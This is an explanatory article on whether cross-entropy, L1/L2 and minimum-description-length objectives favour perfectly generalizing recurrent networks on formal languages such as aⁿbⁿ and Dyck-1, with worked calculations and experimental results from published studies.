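# Do standard training objectives favour the network that generalizes perfectly on a formal language?

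## Formal languages, training objectives and what counts as an optimum

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. Each string is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet, and the set usually has infinitely many members. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and every other string with a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. Researchers use such languages to test neural networks because the rule determines the right answer at every length. They can train a network on short strings and test it on long ones to see whether it has learned the rule or only something that resembles the rule on short strings. Correct behaviour on strings longer than any in the training data is called length generalization.

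In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) wrote that they knew of no network trained by gradient descent on aⁿbⁿ or matched brackets that had performed well on strings orders of magnitude longer than its training strings, although networks that are correct at every length can be built by hand. They suspected that the cause was the training objective, the quantity that the search minimizes, rather than the search procedure, which is the usual explanation. If a flawed network scores better on the objective than a perfect one, a more thorough search can produce a network that generalizes worse.

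### Counters and stacks

Languages differ in the memory they require. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the grammars that generate them, and each level has a corresponding type of machine. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) explains that all these machines have a finite set of internal states but differ in the memory attached to it. The finite states alone can recognize a language such as "one a, then any number of b's", but not aⁿbⁿ, because the machine has to remember the number of a's, which has no upper limit. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, adds a counter that goes up by one at each a and down by one at each b. The machine accepts if the counter ends at zero and the finite states have detected no a after a b.

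Dyck-1, the language of well-matched brackets of one kind, also needs only a counter, with the extra condition that the count never falls below zero. Dyck-2 has two kinds of bracket. It contains ([]) but not ([)], even though each kind balances in both strings, so the machine has to remember the order in which the brackets opened. After m opening brackets there are 2^m possible orders, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. A counter machine cannot distinguish them all once m is large enough, because its number of possible configurations grows only polynomially with the length of the input, as Merrill notes. A stack, which is a memory that adds and removes items at one end only, is enough. The machine pushes each opening bracket onto the stack and, at each closing bracket, removes the top item and checks that the two match.

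Two counters can handle aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which a single stack cannot, so a stack is not simply a better counter. But *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) notes that counter machines that take one step per symbol fail on palindromes, even though these belong to a lower level of the Chomsky hierarchy than aⁿbⁿcⁿ. In practice, Dyck-2 has been harder to learn than aⁿbⁿcⁿ. None of the recurrent networks trained in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) learned it.

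### Predicting the next symbol

The theory of these machines concerns recognizers, which read a whole string and accept or reject it. Most of the experiments on training objectives use a different task, next-symbol prediction. The network reads one symbol at a time and gives a probability to each symbol that might follow, including a marker for the end of the string. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object that prediction is only a proxy for recognition and that results on one do not automatically carry over to the other. The objection has less force when the standard is exact probabilities. A predictor that matches the true probabilities everywhere gives a probability above zero to the strings of the language and to no others, so it settles membership as well. (Many networks compute their outputs with a softmax,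 a function that turns scores into probabilities and can approach zero without reaching it. For them the match is very close rather than exact.)

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, adopt this strict standard for what they and Lan and colleagues call a golden network, a network known to give the correct output for every string of a language and used as a reference point for testing objectives. They argue that it isn't enough for a network to give the right symbol the highest probability, since it can do that everywhere and still get the probabilities wrong.

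The networks in most of these studies are recurrent. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each symbol to the next. In the simplest case, the new state is a weighted sum of the current input and the old state, h_t = w_x·x_t + w_h·h_{t−1}, and training adjusts the weights. A nonlinear function usually follows the sum. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1. A sigmoid or tanh unit is saturated when a very large positive or negative input makes its output practically 0, 1 or −1. Even a single unit without a nonlinear function can count. If a is coded as +1, b as −1, and both weights are 1, the state equals the number of a's minus the number of b's. If w_h is 0.99 instead, the network still looks right on short strings but goes wrong on long ones, because the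 state is −0.09 after three a's followed by three b's, and −15.6 after fifty of each.

Training also needs a number for how bad the predictions are. The standard choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the symbol that actually came next, summed or averaged over the data:

cross-entropy = −Σ log q(c_t)

Here c_t is the symbol at step t and q is the probability the network assigns to it. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss on a symbol is zero if the network predicted it with probability 1, one bit if it predicted it with probability ½, and infinite if it predicted it with probability 0.

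A network overfits when it reaches a low cross-entropy on its training strings by fitting accidents of the sample. The usual remedy is to add a regularizer R to the loss, a term that penalizes some kinds of network. Training then minimizes cross-entropy + λ·R, where λ is the regularization strength. L1 regularization sets R to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, Σ|w|, and L2 sets it to the sum of their squares, Σw². L1 tends to drive many weights to exactly zero, while L2 shrinks all of them.

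A training objective gives a score to every setting of the network's weights. The global minimum is the setting with the lowest score, and a local minimum is a setting whose score is no higher than that of any nearby setting. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the score, so it can stop at a local minimum far from the global one.

### Expressing, ranking and reaching the solution

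The complaint that training fails to find the golden network conflates three questions: whether the architecture can express the perfect solution, whether the objective ranks it first, and whether the optimizer reaches it.

Building a golden network by hand shows that its architecture can express a perfect solution for a given language. Proofs of expressive power show this for whole classes of languages but, as Butoi and colleagues point out, they typically don't establish whether training can find these solutions.

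How an objective ranks networks can be studied without training, by computing its value for the golden network and for a rival. A single rival that scores lower but gives wrong answers on long strings is enough to prove that the golden network is not the global minimum. Proving that it is the global minimum is much harder, because that is a claim about every possible network, and Lan and colleagues concede that their exploration of the weights around two networks cannot be exhaustive. Abudy and colleagues therefore set a more modest test, which requires that the golden network be at least a local minimum and that training that starts from it end at a network at least as good.

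Whether the optimizer reaches the network with the lowest objective value depends on where it starts, how it moves and when it stops. If it stops early, it can end at a network that generalizes well, even though the objective gives a lower score to an overfitted network it could have reached later. Abudy and colleagues allow that gradient descent may owe its successes to this kind of incomplete minimization, but reply that this does not make a wrong objective right. That is a fair criticism of the objective, but it is not evidence that trained networks must end up where the objective is lowest. An explanation of why networks generalize has to distinguish the network that minimizes the objective from the one that training reaches.

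### The description-length objective

The main alternative to L1 and L2 in this debate comes from the minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It treats learning as compression. A sender has to transmit some data and may first transmit a hypothesis that makes the data cheaper to send. The best hypothesis is the one that minimizes the total

|H| + |D:H|

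where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the data with its help. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this the two-part code. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, state it for neural networks in the same form, with the weights as the hypothesis, and read the first part as a penalty: weights that take more bits to describe must save more bits on the data to be worth selecting.

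The second part is the same as cross-entropy. Any probability distribution has a code that uses −log₂ P bits, up to rounding, for an outcome of probability P. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends. For example, three outcomes with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼ can have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. If the code is based on the network's predictions, the length of the encoded data is the sum of −log₂ q over all symbols, where q is the probability the network gave to the symbol that occurred. This sum is the total cross-entropy in bits. The description-length objective is therefore cross-entropy plus a regularizer, with |H| in place of λ·R. Both parts are in bits, so the principle determines their relative weight, which otherwise has to be set by choosing λ.

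The first part, |H|, is less settled. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, and that the basic two-part principle doesn't specify which code to use. An arbitrary real number has infinitely many digits, so network weights have to be rounded, and the precision affects the trade-off, as Yang and colleagues note. The studies of formal languages write each weight as a fraction and count the bits of its numerator and denominator. The resulting |H| changes in jumps as a weight changes, so ordinary gradient descent cannot minimize it.

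### What the true model costs

Take aⁿbⁿ with n at least 1, and let each string stop growing with probability 0.3 after each a. This is the distribution that Abudy and colleagues use. The first a is certain. After every a comes what amounts to the toss of a biased coin: with probability 0.3 the next symbol is b, and with probability 0.7 it is another a. From the first b onward everything is certain, including the end of the string, and costs a perfect model nothing. A string with n a's therefore costs

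log₂(1/0.3) + (n − 1)·log₂(1/0.7) = 1.737 + 0.515·(n − 1) bits.

One toss has an entropy of H(0.3) = −0.3·log₂ 0.3 − 0.7·log₂ 0.7 = 0.881 bits, and a string takes 1/0.3, or about 3.33, tosses on average. The true model therefore encodes a string in an average of H(0.3)/0.3 = 2.94 bits. No other set of predictions gives a lower average. This follows from a theorem that Grünwald calls the information inequality, which states that when data come from a distribution P, the code built on P has the shortest expected length.

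Lan and colleagues report the same quantity in different units, as a training loss of 0.358 for their hand-built network. They average over symbols, and their version of the language includes the empty string, so a string involves 5.67 predictions on average. 2.94 bits is 2.04 nats, and dividing by 5.67 gives 0.36 nats per prediction.

### Why it loses on a finite sample

The information inequality is about averages over the true distribution. A training set is a sample. Suppose it has N strings with T a's in all, which makes T tosses, of which N came out as "stop". A model that counts perfectly and gives "stop" the probability q has a cost of

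−N·log₂ q − (T − N)·log₂(1 − q)

on the sample. This is lowest at q = N/T, the observed frequency. The true value of 0.3 ties with it only if N/T is exactly 0.3. With 1,000 strings that would take 3,333⅓ a's, so it cannot happen.

The size of the gain is easy to estimate. Near its lowest point the cost curve is close to a parabola, and moving from 0.3 to the observed frequency saves about

T·(N/T − 0.3)² / (2 · 0.3 · 0.7 · ln 2) bits.

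The squared sampling error (N/T − 0.3)² averages about 0.3 · 0.7/T, so T and the factor 0.3 · 0.7 cancel in the total gain, leaving an average of 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits. As the sample grows, the observed frequency gets closer to 0.3 and the gain per string shrinks towards zero, but the gain is summed over more tosses, so the total stays the same on average. Each further independent parameter that training can fit to the sample adds about another 0.72 bits.

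The golden network does not minimize cross-entropy on the aⁿbⁿ training set of Abudy and colleagues. It encodes the set in 1,531.77 bits, which for 500 strings corresponds to 1,789 a's and an observed stopping frequency of 0.279. Refitting the network's one probability to that frequency would reduce the total by 2.6 bits, to 1,529.15. Only about one sample in eighteen would give a larger reduction. Lan and colleagues consider it trivial that cross-entropy alone leads to overfitting. In their example, a network trained with no penalty and no early stopping reached a cross-entropy of 0.357, compared with 0.358 for the golden network.

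A network with a stopping probability of 0.279 misjudges how common long strings are, but it still counts perfectly and is right at every length about which strings belong to the language. So the refitting argument shows that the golden network is not the exact minimum of cross-entropy, but not that the minimum fails to generalize. The minimum can fail to generalize only if the network is free to fit something that depends on length. In a sample of 1,000 strings that Lan and colleagues drew, the largest n was 21. A network that predicts b with certainty after the twenty-first a, and is otherwise perfect, would save 1.74 bits on every string with n = 21 and lose nothing on the rest of the sample. It would therefore score better than the golden network on cross-entropy alone, even though it is wrong about every longer string.

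### What a regularizer has to offset

For the golden network to be the optimum, a regularizer must add more to the score of each altered network than the alteration saves on the data. Refitting a probability saves 0.72 bits on average, and more when the frequencies in the sample are unusually far from the true probability. The cut-off at 21 saves 1.74 bits for each string of that length. The regularizer must also penalize the counter by less than the counter saves on the data, or the minimum will be a network too simple to count.

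The size of the weights is a poor guide to either alteration. With a softmax output, refitting the stopping probability from 0.3 to 0.279 raises the required difference between the scores for a and b from 0.85 to 0.95, which a penalty on large weights would discourage. If the sample had instead contained too many short strings, the refit would have required a smaller difference, and the same penalty would have favoured it.

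More data alone does not solve this problem. With unlimited data, the golden network minimizes the average cross-entropy because it gives exactly the true probabilities, so the slope there is zero. The L2 term adds a slope of 2λw for each weight w, which is nonzero wherever the golden network has a nonzero weight. For any fixed λ above zero, the minimum of the combined loss therefore lies at a different network. L1 has the same effect, with a slope of λ or −λ at every nonzero weight. Whether the network at the new minimum still counts correctly depends on λ and on the task. If it only has to answer yes or no, a small shift in its weights may change none of its answers.

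Small weights can also hold a lot of information. *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025) gives the extreme example of a network that stores all of *War and Peace* in the digits after the decimal point of one weight. L1 and L2 would penalize that weight only slightly because it is less than 1, but its code length would be as long as the book's.

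Under a two-part code, whether refitting shortens the total depends on how many bits the fitted number takes to write down. The simplest scheme in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) uses log₂(n + 1) bits to state which of the n + 1 possible frequencies a sequence of n yes-or-no outcomes had. For 1,789 tosses that is 10.8 bits, about four times what the refit saves. Grünwald shows that a coarser grid of values reduces this to roughly ½·log₂ n bits, here 5.4, which is still more than the saving. The length grows with the sample size, while the average saving stays at 0.72 bits. Grünwald also reports that, for a wide variety of models, any fixed code that gives the true model a finite length will select it once the sample is large enough.

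A training sample can be too small for the description-length objective to favour the true probability. Abudy and colleagues ran a search on aⁿbⁿ with this objective, starting from a population that included the golden network. The search returned a network with the same |H| of 139 bits, but it encoded the training data in 1,529.39 bits instead of 1,531.77. That figure agrees to the second decimal with a perfect counter whose stopping probability is 2/7 instead of 3/10. If that is what the search found, 2/7 took no more bits to encode than 3/10, so the saving of 2.4 bits on the data decided the result. In the long run, 2/7 uses 0.0024 bits more per string than 3/10. Over 500 strings the difference is 1.2 bits, which is small enough for sampling error to reverse. Over 5,000 strings it is 12 bits, and the objective would very probably favour the true value.

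## A single ReLU cell that counts brackets

In the aⁿbⁿ example, the golden network does not have the lowest loss because the stopping frequency in a sample differs from the true probability. An exact network can also miss the minimum when the rule alone fixes every label and there is no frequency to fit. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023) found this in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* for a recurrent network with a single ReLU unit, whose exact weights were not at the minimum of either loss function they tried.

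The question arose from failures on long strings. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained single-cell ReLU, LSTM and GRU networks on Dyck-1 strings of 2 to 50 brackets and tested them on 100 strings of 1,000 brackets. The LSTM and GRU use sigmoid and tanh units as gates that control what the cell remembers. The researchers kept ten networks of each kind, choosing the ten ReLU networks from 30 runs because many ReLU runs learned nothing. The LSTMs were almost perfect up to 100 brackets, but on the 1,000-bracket strings their first wrong label came on average at position 917, compared with 872 for the ReLU networks and 473 for the GRUs. Only one of the 30 networks, a ReLU network, processed any of these strings without error, and it got four of the 100 right.

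An LSTM can count exactly only if some of its gates saturate, which rarely happened. A ReLU unit can count exactly without saturation if it has the right weights. However, validation loss was a poor indicator of whether a ReLU network had those weights. It explained 9% of the variation in the first point of failure among ReLU networks, compared with 51% among LSTMs.

### The conditions for exact counting

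The cell holds one number, h, which starts at 0 and changes with each bracket:

h_t = max(0, w·x_t + U·h_{t−1} + c)

Here x_t encodes the bracket, w holds the input weights, U is the recurrent weight and c is the bias. The term w·x_t + c equals a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, so the cell's behaviour depends entirely on a, b and U. The cell accepts a string if h is 0 at the end.

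Without the max, the cell is linear and its state can go below zero. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, proved that a linear cell accepts exactly the strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order, if and only if a/b = −1 and U = 1. Six short strings are enough to show that these conditions are necessary. The state must not be 0 after `(`, `)` or `((`, so a and b are not 0 and U is not −1. It must be 0 after `()`, so b = −Ua, which means U is not 0 either. It must also be 0 after both `(())` and `()()`, and equating these two final states and dividing by U gives b − a = U(b − a). So either U = 1 or a = b, but a = b would require U = −1, which is already ruled out. Therefore U = 1 and b = −a.

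The max changes the language. When the state is 0, another closing bracket leaves it at 0, so the cell cannot reject). El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues therefore define semi-Dyck-1, the language of Dyck-1 strings into which any number of extra closing brackets may be inserted anywhere. Every opening bracket still needs a partner later in the string. They prove that a ReLU cell accepts exactly this language if and only if it meets three conditions:

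- a = −b
- a > 0
- U = 1

These conditions are sufficient because each opening bracket then adds *a* to the state, and each closing bracket subtracts *a* without taking the state below 0. The state is therefore always *a* times the number of unmatched opening brackets, and it is 0 exactly when there are none.

For the other direction, suppose that a cell accepts the language. Its state must be positive after ( and 0 after ), so a > 0 and b ≤ 0. After (( the state is a(1 + U), which must be positive, so U > −1. After n opening and n closing brackets, the value before the max is

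(aUⁿ + b)(1 + U + … + Uⁿ⁻¹),

and this must never be positive. If U were greater than 1, aUⁿ would eventually outweigh b, so U ≤ 1. After n opening and n − 1 closing brackets, the state must be positive. If U were between −1 and 1, the value would approach b/(1 − U) as n grew, which is negative. (If b were 0, a shorter string would expose the error: either would leave a positive state or (() would leave 0.) So U = 1. The state after n opening and n − 1 closing brackets is then na + (n − 1)b, which stays positive for every n only if a + b ≥ 0. The string requires a + b ≤ 0, so a = −b.

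This proof needs arbitrarily long strings, whereas the proof for the linear case needed strings of at most four brackets. For example, a ReLU cell with a = 1, b = −1.01 and U = 1 makes its first mistake after 101 opening and 100 closing brackets, when its state reaches 0 while one bracket is still open.

### A recurrent weight of 1.0005

Suppose that a = 1 and b = −1, as they should be, but U = 1.0005. At every step the cell adds 0.05% of its current state to the count. After 300 opening brackets the state is

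(1.0005³⁰⁰ − 1)/0.0005 = 323.6

instead of 300. After 300 closing brackets it should be 0 and is 52.4, and it takes another 54 closing brackets to bring it down to 0. The error is roughly 0.0005 times the sum of all the counts along the way, so it grows with the square of the nesting depth.

The error doesn't change the answer on short strings. In the experiments, a readout decides whether the state counts as zero, and with a readout weight of 1 the threshold is ½. The most deeply nested string of 50 brackets leaves a state of 0.32, so the faulty cell correctly classifies every string of up to 50 brackets, the maximum length in training. It first fails on 32 opening brackets followed by 32 closing ones, which leave a state of 0.52.

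### The loss around the exact weights

El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues gave the network two outputs at each step, one for each bracket. A bracket's label is 1 if it may come next in a Dyck-1 string and 0 if it may not. An opening bracket is always allowed. A closing bracket is allowed unless the count is 0, so predicting its label tests the counter. Each output is a sigmoid of the weighted state plus a bias. One loss they used was the mean squared difference between output and label, and the other was binary cross-entropy, the version of cross-entropy for labels of 0 and 1.

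With a = 1, b = −1 and U = 1, the network made no mistakes on any test set, including ten "zigzag" strings of 2,000 brackets that alternate between long runs of opening and closing brackets. Heatmaps over an 11-by-11 grid, with U from 0.9995 to 1.0005 and a from 0.98 to 1.02, show both losses on 5,000 validation strings and the first point of failure on strings of 1,000 brackets. The exact weights never failed, but each loss was lowest elsewhere on the grid. The same was true for six other sizes of b, from 0.5 to 2.

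### Training from random and from exact weights

Training ran for 30 epochs on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 brackets. Some runs started from random weights and others from the exact weights, with or without a trainable bias in the ReLU unit. The results cover only the runs that converged, meaning that their loss fell substantially below its initial value. For the networks trained on Dyck-1, the table gives the mean percentage of strings on which every label was right and the mean position of the first failure on Dyck-1 strings of 1,000 brackets.

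| Loss | Starting weights | Runs that converged | Dyck-1, 52–100 brackets | Dyck-1, 1,000 brackets | First failure | Semi-Dyck-1, 1,000 brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | random | 12 of 35 | 62.4 | 0.4 | 846 | 99.0 |
| Squared error | exact | 10 of 10 | 76.1 | 1.2 | 905 | 98.0 |
| Squared error | exact, with bias | 8 of 10 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 757 | 90.8 |
| Cross-entropy | random | 6 of 10 | 83.9 | 8.3 | 848 | 99.3 |
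| Cross-entropy | exact | 10 of 10 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 844 | 90.0 |
| Cross-entropy | exact, with bias | 7 of 10 | 72.2 | 0.0 | 703 | 96.0 |

No trained network met the three conditions. The runs that started from exact weights are the most informative, because the optimizer only had to stay at the solution. All 20 of these runs without a bias converged, which by the paper's criterion means that each reached a loss well below that of the exact weights. As the loss fell, their average score on the 1,000-bracket strings dropped from 100% to 1.2% or 2.9%.

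The first points of failure overstate how well the trained networks count. In the 1,000-bracket Dyck-1 strings, the count is 0 at only 0.2% of positions, about two per string, one of which is the end. A network whose count has drifted by several units still gives correct labels until the true count comes close to 0. A first failure at position 846 is therefore not evidence that the network counted accurately until then.

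The same networks did far better on semi-Dyck-1 strings, as the last column shows. The 90.0% in that column comes from nine perfect networks and one that got every string wrong. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues made these strings by turning each opening bracket into a closing one with probability ½, which lowered the average count in the 1,000-bracket strings from 27.2 to 0.7 and the average peak from 56 to 7. They attribute the better results to these low counts, since the count multiplies any error in U. Surplus closing brackets probably also help, because they return the state to exactly 0, which erases any small error. On the semi-Dyck-1 versions of the zigzag strings, where the count peaks at 24 on average, the networks trained from random weights with squared error got only 44% right.

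Training on semi-Dyck-1 did not produce exact counters either. From random weights, 5 of 25 runs converged with squared error and 1 of 16 with cross-entropy. The five networks that converged with squared error got every 1,000-bracket semi-Dyck-1 string right, but only 3.2% of the Dyck-1 strings of that length.

### Why the optimum moves

The labels contain no noise, which rules out sampling error, but the readout can explain the result. With a readout weight of 1 and the exact network's bias of −0.5, the output for a closing bracket is σ(h − 0.5), where σ is the sigmoid. This is 0.38 at a count of 0, 0.62 at a count of 1 and 0.82 at a count of 2. All three outputs are on the correct side of ½, but none equals its label, so the loss can still fall if the states move further from the threshold.

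The simplest way to lower the loss is to double both a and b. The cell still counts exactly. Its state stays at 0 when the count is 0, and all its other states double, which brings their outputs closer to 1. So with this readout, no exact counter is a minimum of the loss as long as a and b are both free to change.

The heatmaps hold b fixed, which rules out this change, but raising a alone also lowers the loss. If a is slightly above 1, each state is too high by an amount proportional to the number of opening brackets so far. This raises the loss where the count returns to 0 and lowers it where the count is positive. Each return to 0 comes right after a position with a count of 1 and the same number of opening brackets so far. The outputs at these two positions are equally far from their labels, so for a small change the two effects cancel under either loss. The remaining positions all have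 positive counts, so the loss falls there. On (()), raising a from 1 to 1.02 lowers the total cross-entropy of this output from 1.624 to 1.609 nats, although the final state is then 0.04 instead of 0. The same argument applies to any string with brackets nested at least two deep. A small increase in U raises the loss on (()) but lowers it on ((())).

The shallow sigmoid readout accounts for the displaced optimum in the heatmaps, and a steeper one would move the optimum back. Suppose the output is σ(k(h − ½)) with a large k. The loss then depends almost entirely on the states closest to the wrong side of the threshold. The exact weights keep every state at least ½ away from it. With b = −1, three short strings are enough to rule out all other positive values of a and U. The string ( requires a ≥ 1, () requires aU ≤ 1, and (() requires aU(1 + U) ≥ 2. Only a = 1 and U = 1 satisfy all three conditions.

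This does not fully account for the training results, because training can also change b and the readout. If a network puts every training position on the correct side of the threshold, steepening its readout pushes its cross-entropy towards 0. This works as well for the cell with U = 1.0005 as for the exact one. Among the 12 networks trained from random weights with squared error, U peaked at 1, but a/b averaged slightly above −1, so closing brackets subtracted a little too much. That error adds little to the loss when a and b are large, because the ReLU sets negative values to 0.

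### A readout that can match the labels

When a network's output can be exactly 0 or 1, moving away from the exact weights no longer lowers the loss. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Experiments in Learning Dyck-1 Languages with Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared a sigmoid trained with cross-entropy against an output clipped to the range from 0 to 1 and trained with squared error. They tested a linear counter and a larger ReLU network that recognizes Dyck-1, with one label at the end of each string. Both networks started from correct weights. With the clipped output, they stayed at 100% accuracy on every test length. With the sigmoid and training strings of up to eight brackets, accuracy on strings of 50 brackets fell to 93.3% for the counter and 48.0% for the recognizer.

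In *What Really Counts*, El-Naggar (2024) explains that the clipped output of the correct network equals the label, so the loss is 0 and training leaves the weights unchanged. Adding an L1 or L2 penalty to the clipped linear counter brought the problem back, and its accuracy on a set of strings of 4 to 60 brackets fell from 100% to 42.1%. This is expected, because the loss has zero gradient at the correct weights, while the penalty does not.

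The same reasoning applies to the single ReLU cell, although neither study trained it with a clipped output. At the exact weights its states are 0, 1, 2, …, and clipping turns them into the labels 0, 1, 1, …. The loss is 0, so the exact weights are a global minimum, but not the only one. A cell with a = 10, b = −10.3 and U = 1 also has a loss of 0 on every Dyck-1 string of up to 50 brackets. It fails when a string nests deeply enough. After 34 opening and 33 closing brackets, its state is 0.1, so its output is below ½, although the label is 1.

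When trained from random weights on strings of up to eight brackets, linear counters with the clipped output averaged 88.3% accuracy on strings of 50, compared with 92.7% for those with the sigmoid. On strings of 20, the clipped counters averaged 90.0%, with a worst run of 50% and a best of 100%, which is consistent with eight perfect runs and two at chance. Training also failed to repair small errors in the weights. When El-Naggar perturbed the correct weights by up to 0.1 before training, accuracy on the longer strings was only 54.4% afterwards. Rounding the trained weights to whole numbers restored it to 100%.

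## Recurrent networks evolved under a description-length score

Rounding repaired El-Naggar's trained counters because the correct weights are whole numbers. A regularizer can favour such weights from the start if it penalizes the length of a weight's encoding instead of its magnitude. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2022) used this idea as a training objective, searching for networks with the lowest |H| + |D:H|.

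### A network as a string of bits

The networks are directed graphs of units. Each unit applies an activation function to the sum of its weighted inputs. Forward connections carry a unit's current value, and recurrent connections carry its value from the previous time step. A network's code contains the number of units, followed by each unit's activation function, number of outgoing connections, the connections themselves, and its bias, if it has one. Each connection is encoded as the target unit's number, a weight, and one bit that marks it as forward or recurrent. Each activation function adds a fixed number of bits to the code: 0 for the linear function, 2 for squaring, 4 each for ReLU, the sigmoid and rounding down, and 8 for the unit step function, which outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 for all others.

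A weight is a signed fraction. The sign takes one bit. The numerator and denominator each begin with a row of ones, one for every digit of the number in binary, followed by a zero and then the binary digits. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101. The ones tell the receiver how many digits to read after the zero, which makes the code prefix-free. A number with L binary digits takes 2L + 1 bits. In their later LSTM study, Lan and colleagues write out the weight 2/5 in full: 1 for the sign, 11010 for 2 and 1110101 for 5, or 13 bits. (Their general formula has log₂ n ones, rounded up, which is one fewer when n is a power of two. The lengths below follow the written-out example.)

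| Weight | Code length in bits | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/5 | 13 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 1/10 | 13 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 127 | 19 | 127 | 16,129 |
| 1117/50,000 | 57 | 0.022 | 0.0005 |

Abudy and colleagues use the last weight, 0.02234, as an example of a number that is smaller than 1/10 but more complex. L2 penalizes 127 about 32 million times as heavily as 0.02234, although the code for 127 is only a third as long. Lan and colleagues' hand-built LSTM needs large weights to saturate its gates. They chose 127 because 128 has one more binary digit and would take 2 more bits to encode.

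Siegelmann and Sontag's construction shows how a small number, like the weight that stored *War and Peace*, can carry so much information. It holds a whole stack of zeros and ones in a number below 1. Each item becomes a base-4 digit, 1 for a zero and 3 for a one, so the stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Multiplying by 4 gives 3.4375. The whole part is 3, so the top item is a one, and the remaining 0.4375 encodes the rest of the stack. However tall the stack grows, the L1 and L2 penalties on the number stay below 1, while each further item adds about 8 bits to the number's code. Siegelmann and Sontag kept such numbers in the network's activations, but a weight could hold one too.

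The formula is undefined for zero, because zero has no logarithm. The code still needs a codeword for zero, at least to record that an output unit has no outgoing connections. If zero counts as a one-digit number, it takes 3 bits, and a weight of 0/1 takes 7 bits, the same as a weight of 1. This matters little for the weights of an evolved network, which can drop a connection instead of setting its weight to zero, but in a fixed architecture every unused weight adds to the length.

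Two of the flawed counters described earlier take many bits to encode under this code. The recurrent weight of 1.0005 is 2001/2000 and takes 47 bits, compared with 7 for the correct weight of 1. The aⁿbⁿ network that stops counting at 21 has to store that limit, which takes 15 bits as a weight, not counting the units and connections that use it. The limit saves 1.74 bits on each training string of that length, so it can shorten the total description only if the training set contains at least nine such strings.

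### Searching by mutation

Lan and colleagues searched for networks with a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. They could not use gradient descent because a small change in a weight can make the length of its code jump. Changing a weight from 1/2 to 501/1000 hardly alters the network's predictions, but it lengthens the weight's code from 9 bits to 41. They also wanted the search to add and remove units, which small changes to the weights cannot do.

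The search begins with 500 random networks that have no hidden units. At each step, it draws two networks at random and compares their scores. It copies the network with the lower score, mutates the copy and replaces the other network with it. A mutation can add or remove a unit, a connection or a bias, change an activation function, flip the sign of a weight, or change its numerator or denominator. Only the network with the higher score is ever replaced, so the best score in a population never gets worse.

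Each generation had 500 steps, and a run lasted 25,000 generations. Lan and colleagues ran 250 populations in parallel as "islands" to keep the search from settling too early on one design. The islands exchanged two networks every 30 minutes or 1,000 generations, whichever came first. In their released code, incoming networks replace those that lose further pairwise comparisons. A full run produced about 3.1 billion mutated networks, and each task had three runs.

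### Results on small samples

For the counting languages, Lan and colleagues drew 100 or 500 training strings, with n from the same distribution as before. The largest n was 14 in the samples of 100 and 22 in the samples of 500. The test strings covered roughly the next thousand values of n or, for aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, 2,500 pairs of n and m. They measured accuracy only at the steps where the next symbol is certain. Dyck strings have no such steps, so for them accuracy is the share of steps at which the network gives every illegal symbol a probability below 0.005.

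The comparison networks were LSTMs, GRUs and Elman networks (simple recurrent networks) with hidden states of 2 to 128 numbers, trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy with L1, L2 or no regularization. Each of the 84 configurations was run three times. The table shows the network of each kind that did best on the test set, chosen from 252 candidates for the standard networks and three for the evolved ones. The last column gives cross-entropy on the test set in bits per symbol, after training on the larger sample.

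| Task | Evolved, 100 examples (%) | Evolved, 500 examples (%) | Best standard network, 500 examples (%) | Cross-entropy: evolved / standard / optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.258 / 0.510 / 0.258 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 96.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.172 / 0.554 / 0.172 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 68.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.135 / 0.636 / 0.129 |
| aⁿb²ⁿ | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.172 / 0.347 / 0.172 |
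| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | 98.9 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 0.268 / 0.451 / 0.269 |
| Dyck-1 | 69.9 | 100.0 | 10.8 | 0.887 / 0.930 / 0.882 |
| Addition (400 examples in the larger set) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.4 | 0 / 0.721 / 0 |

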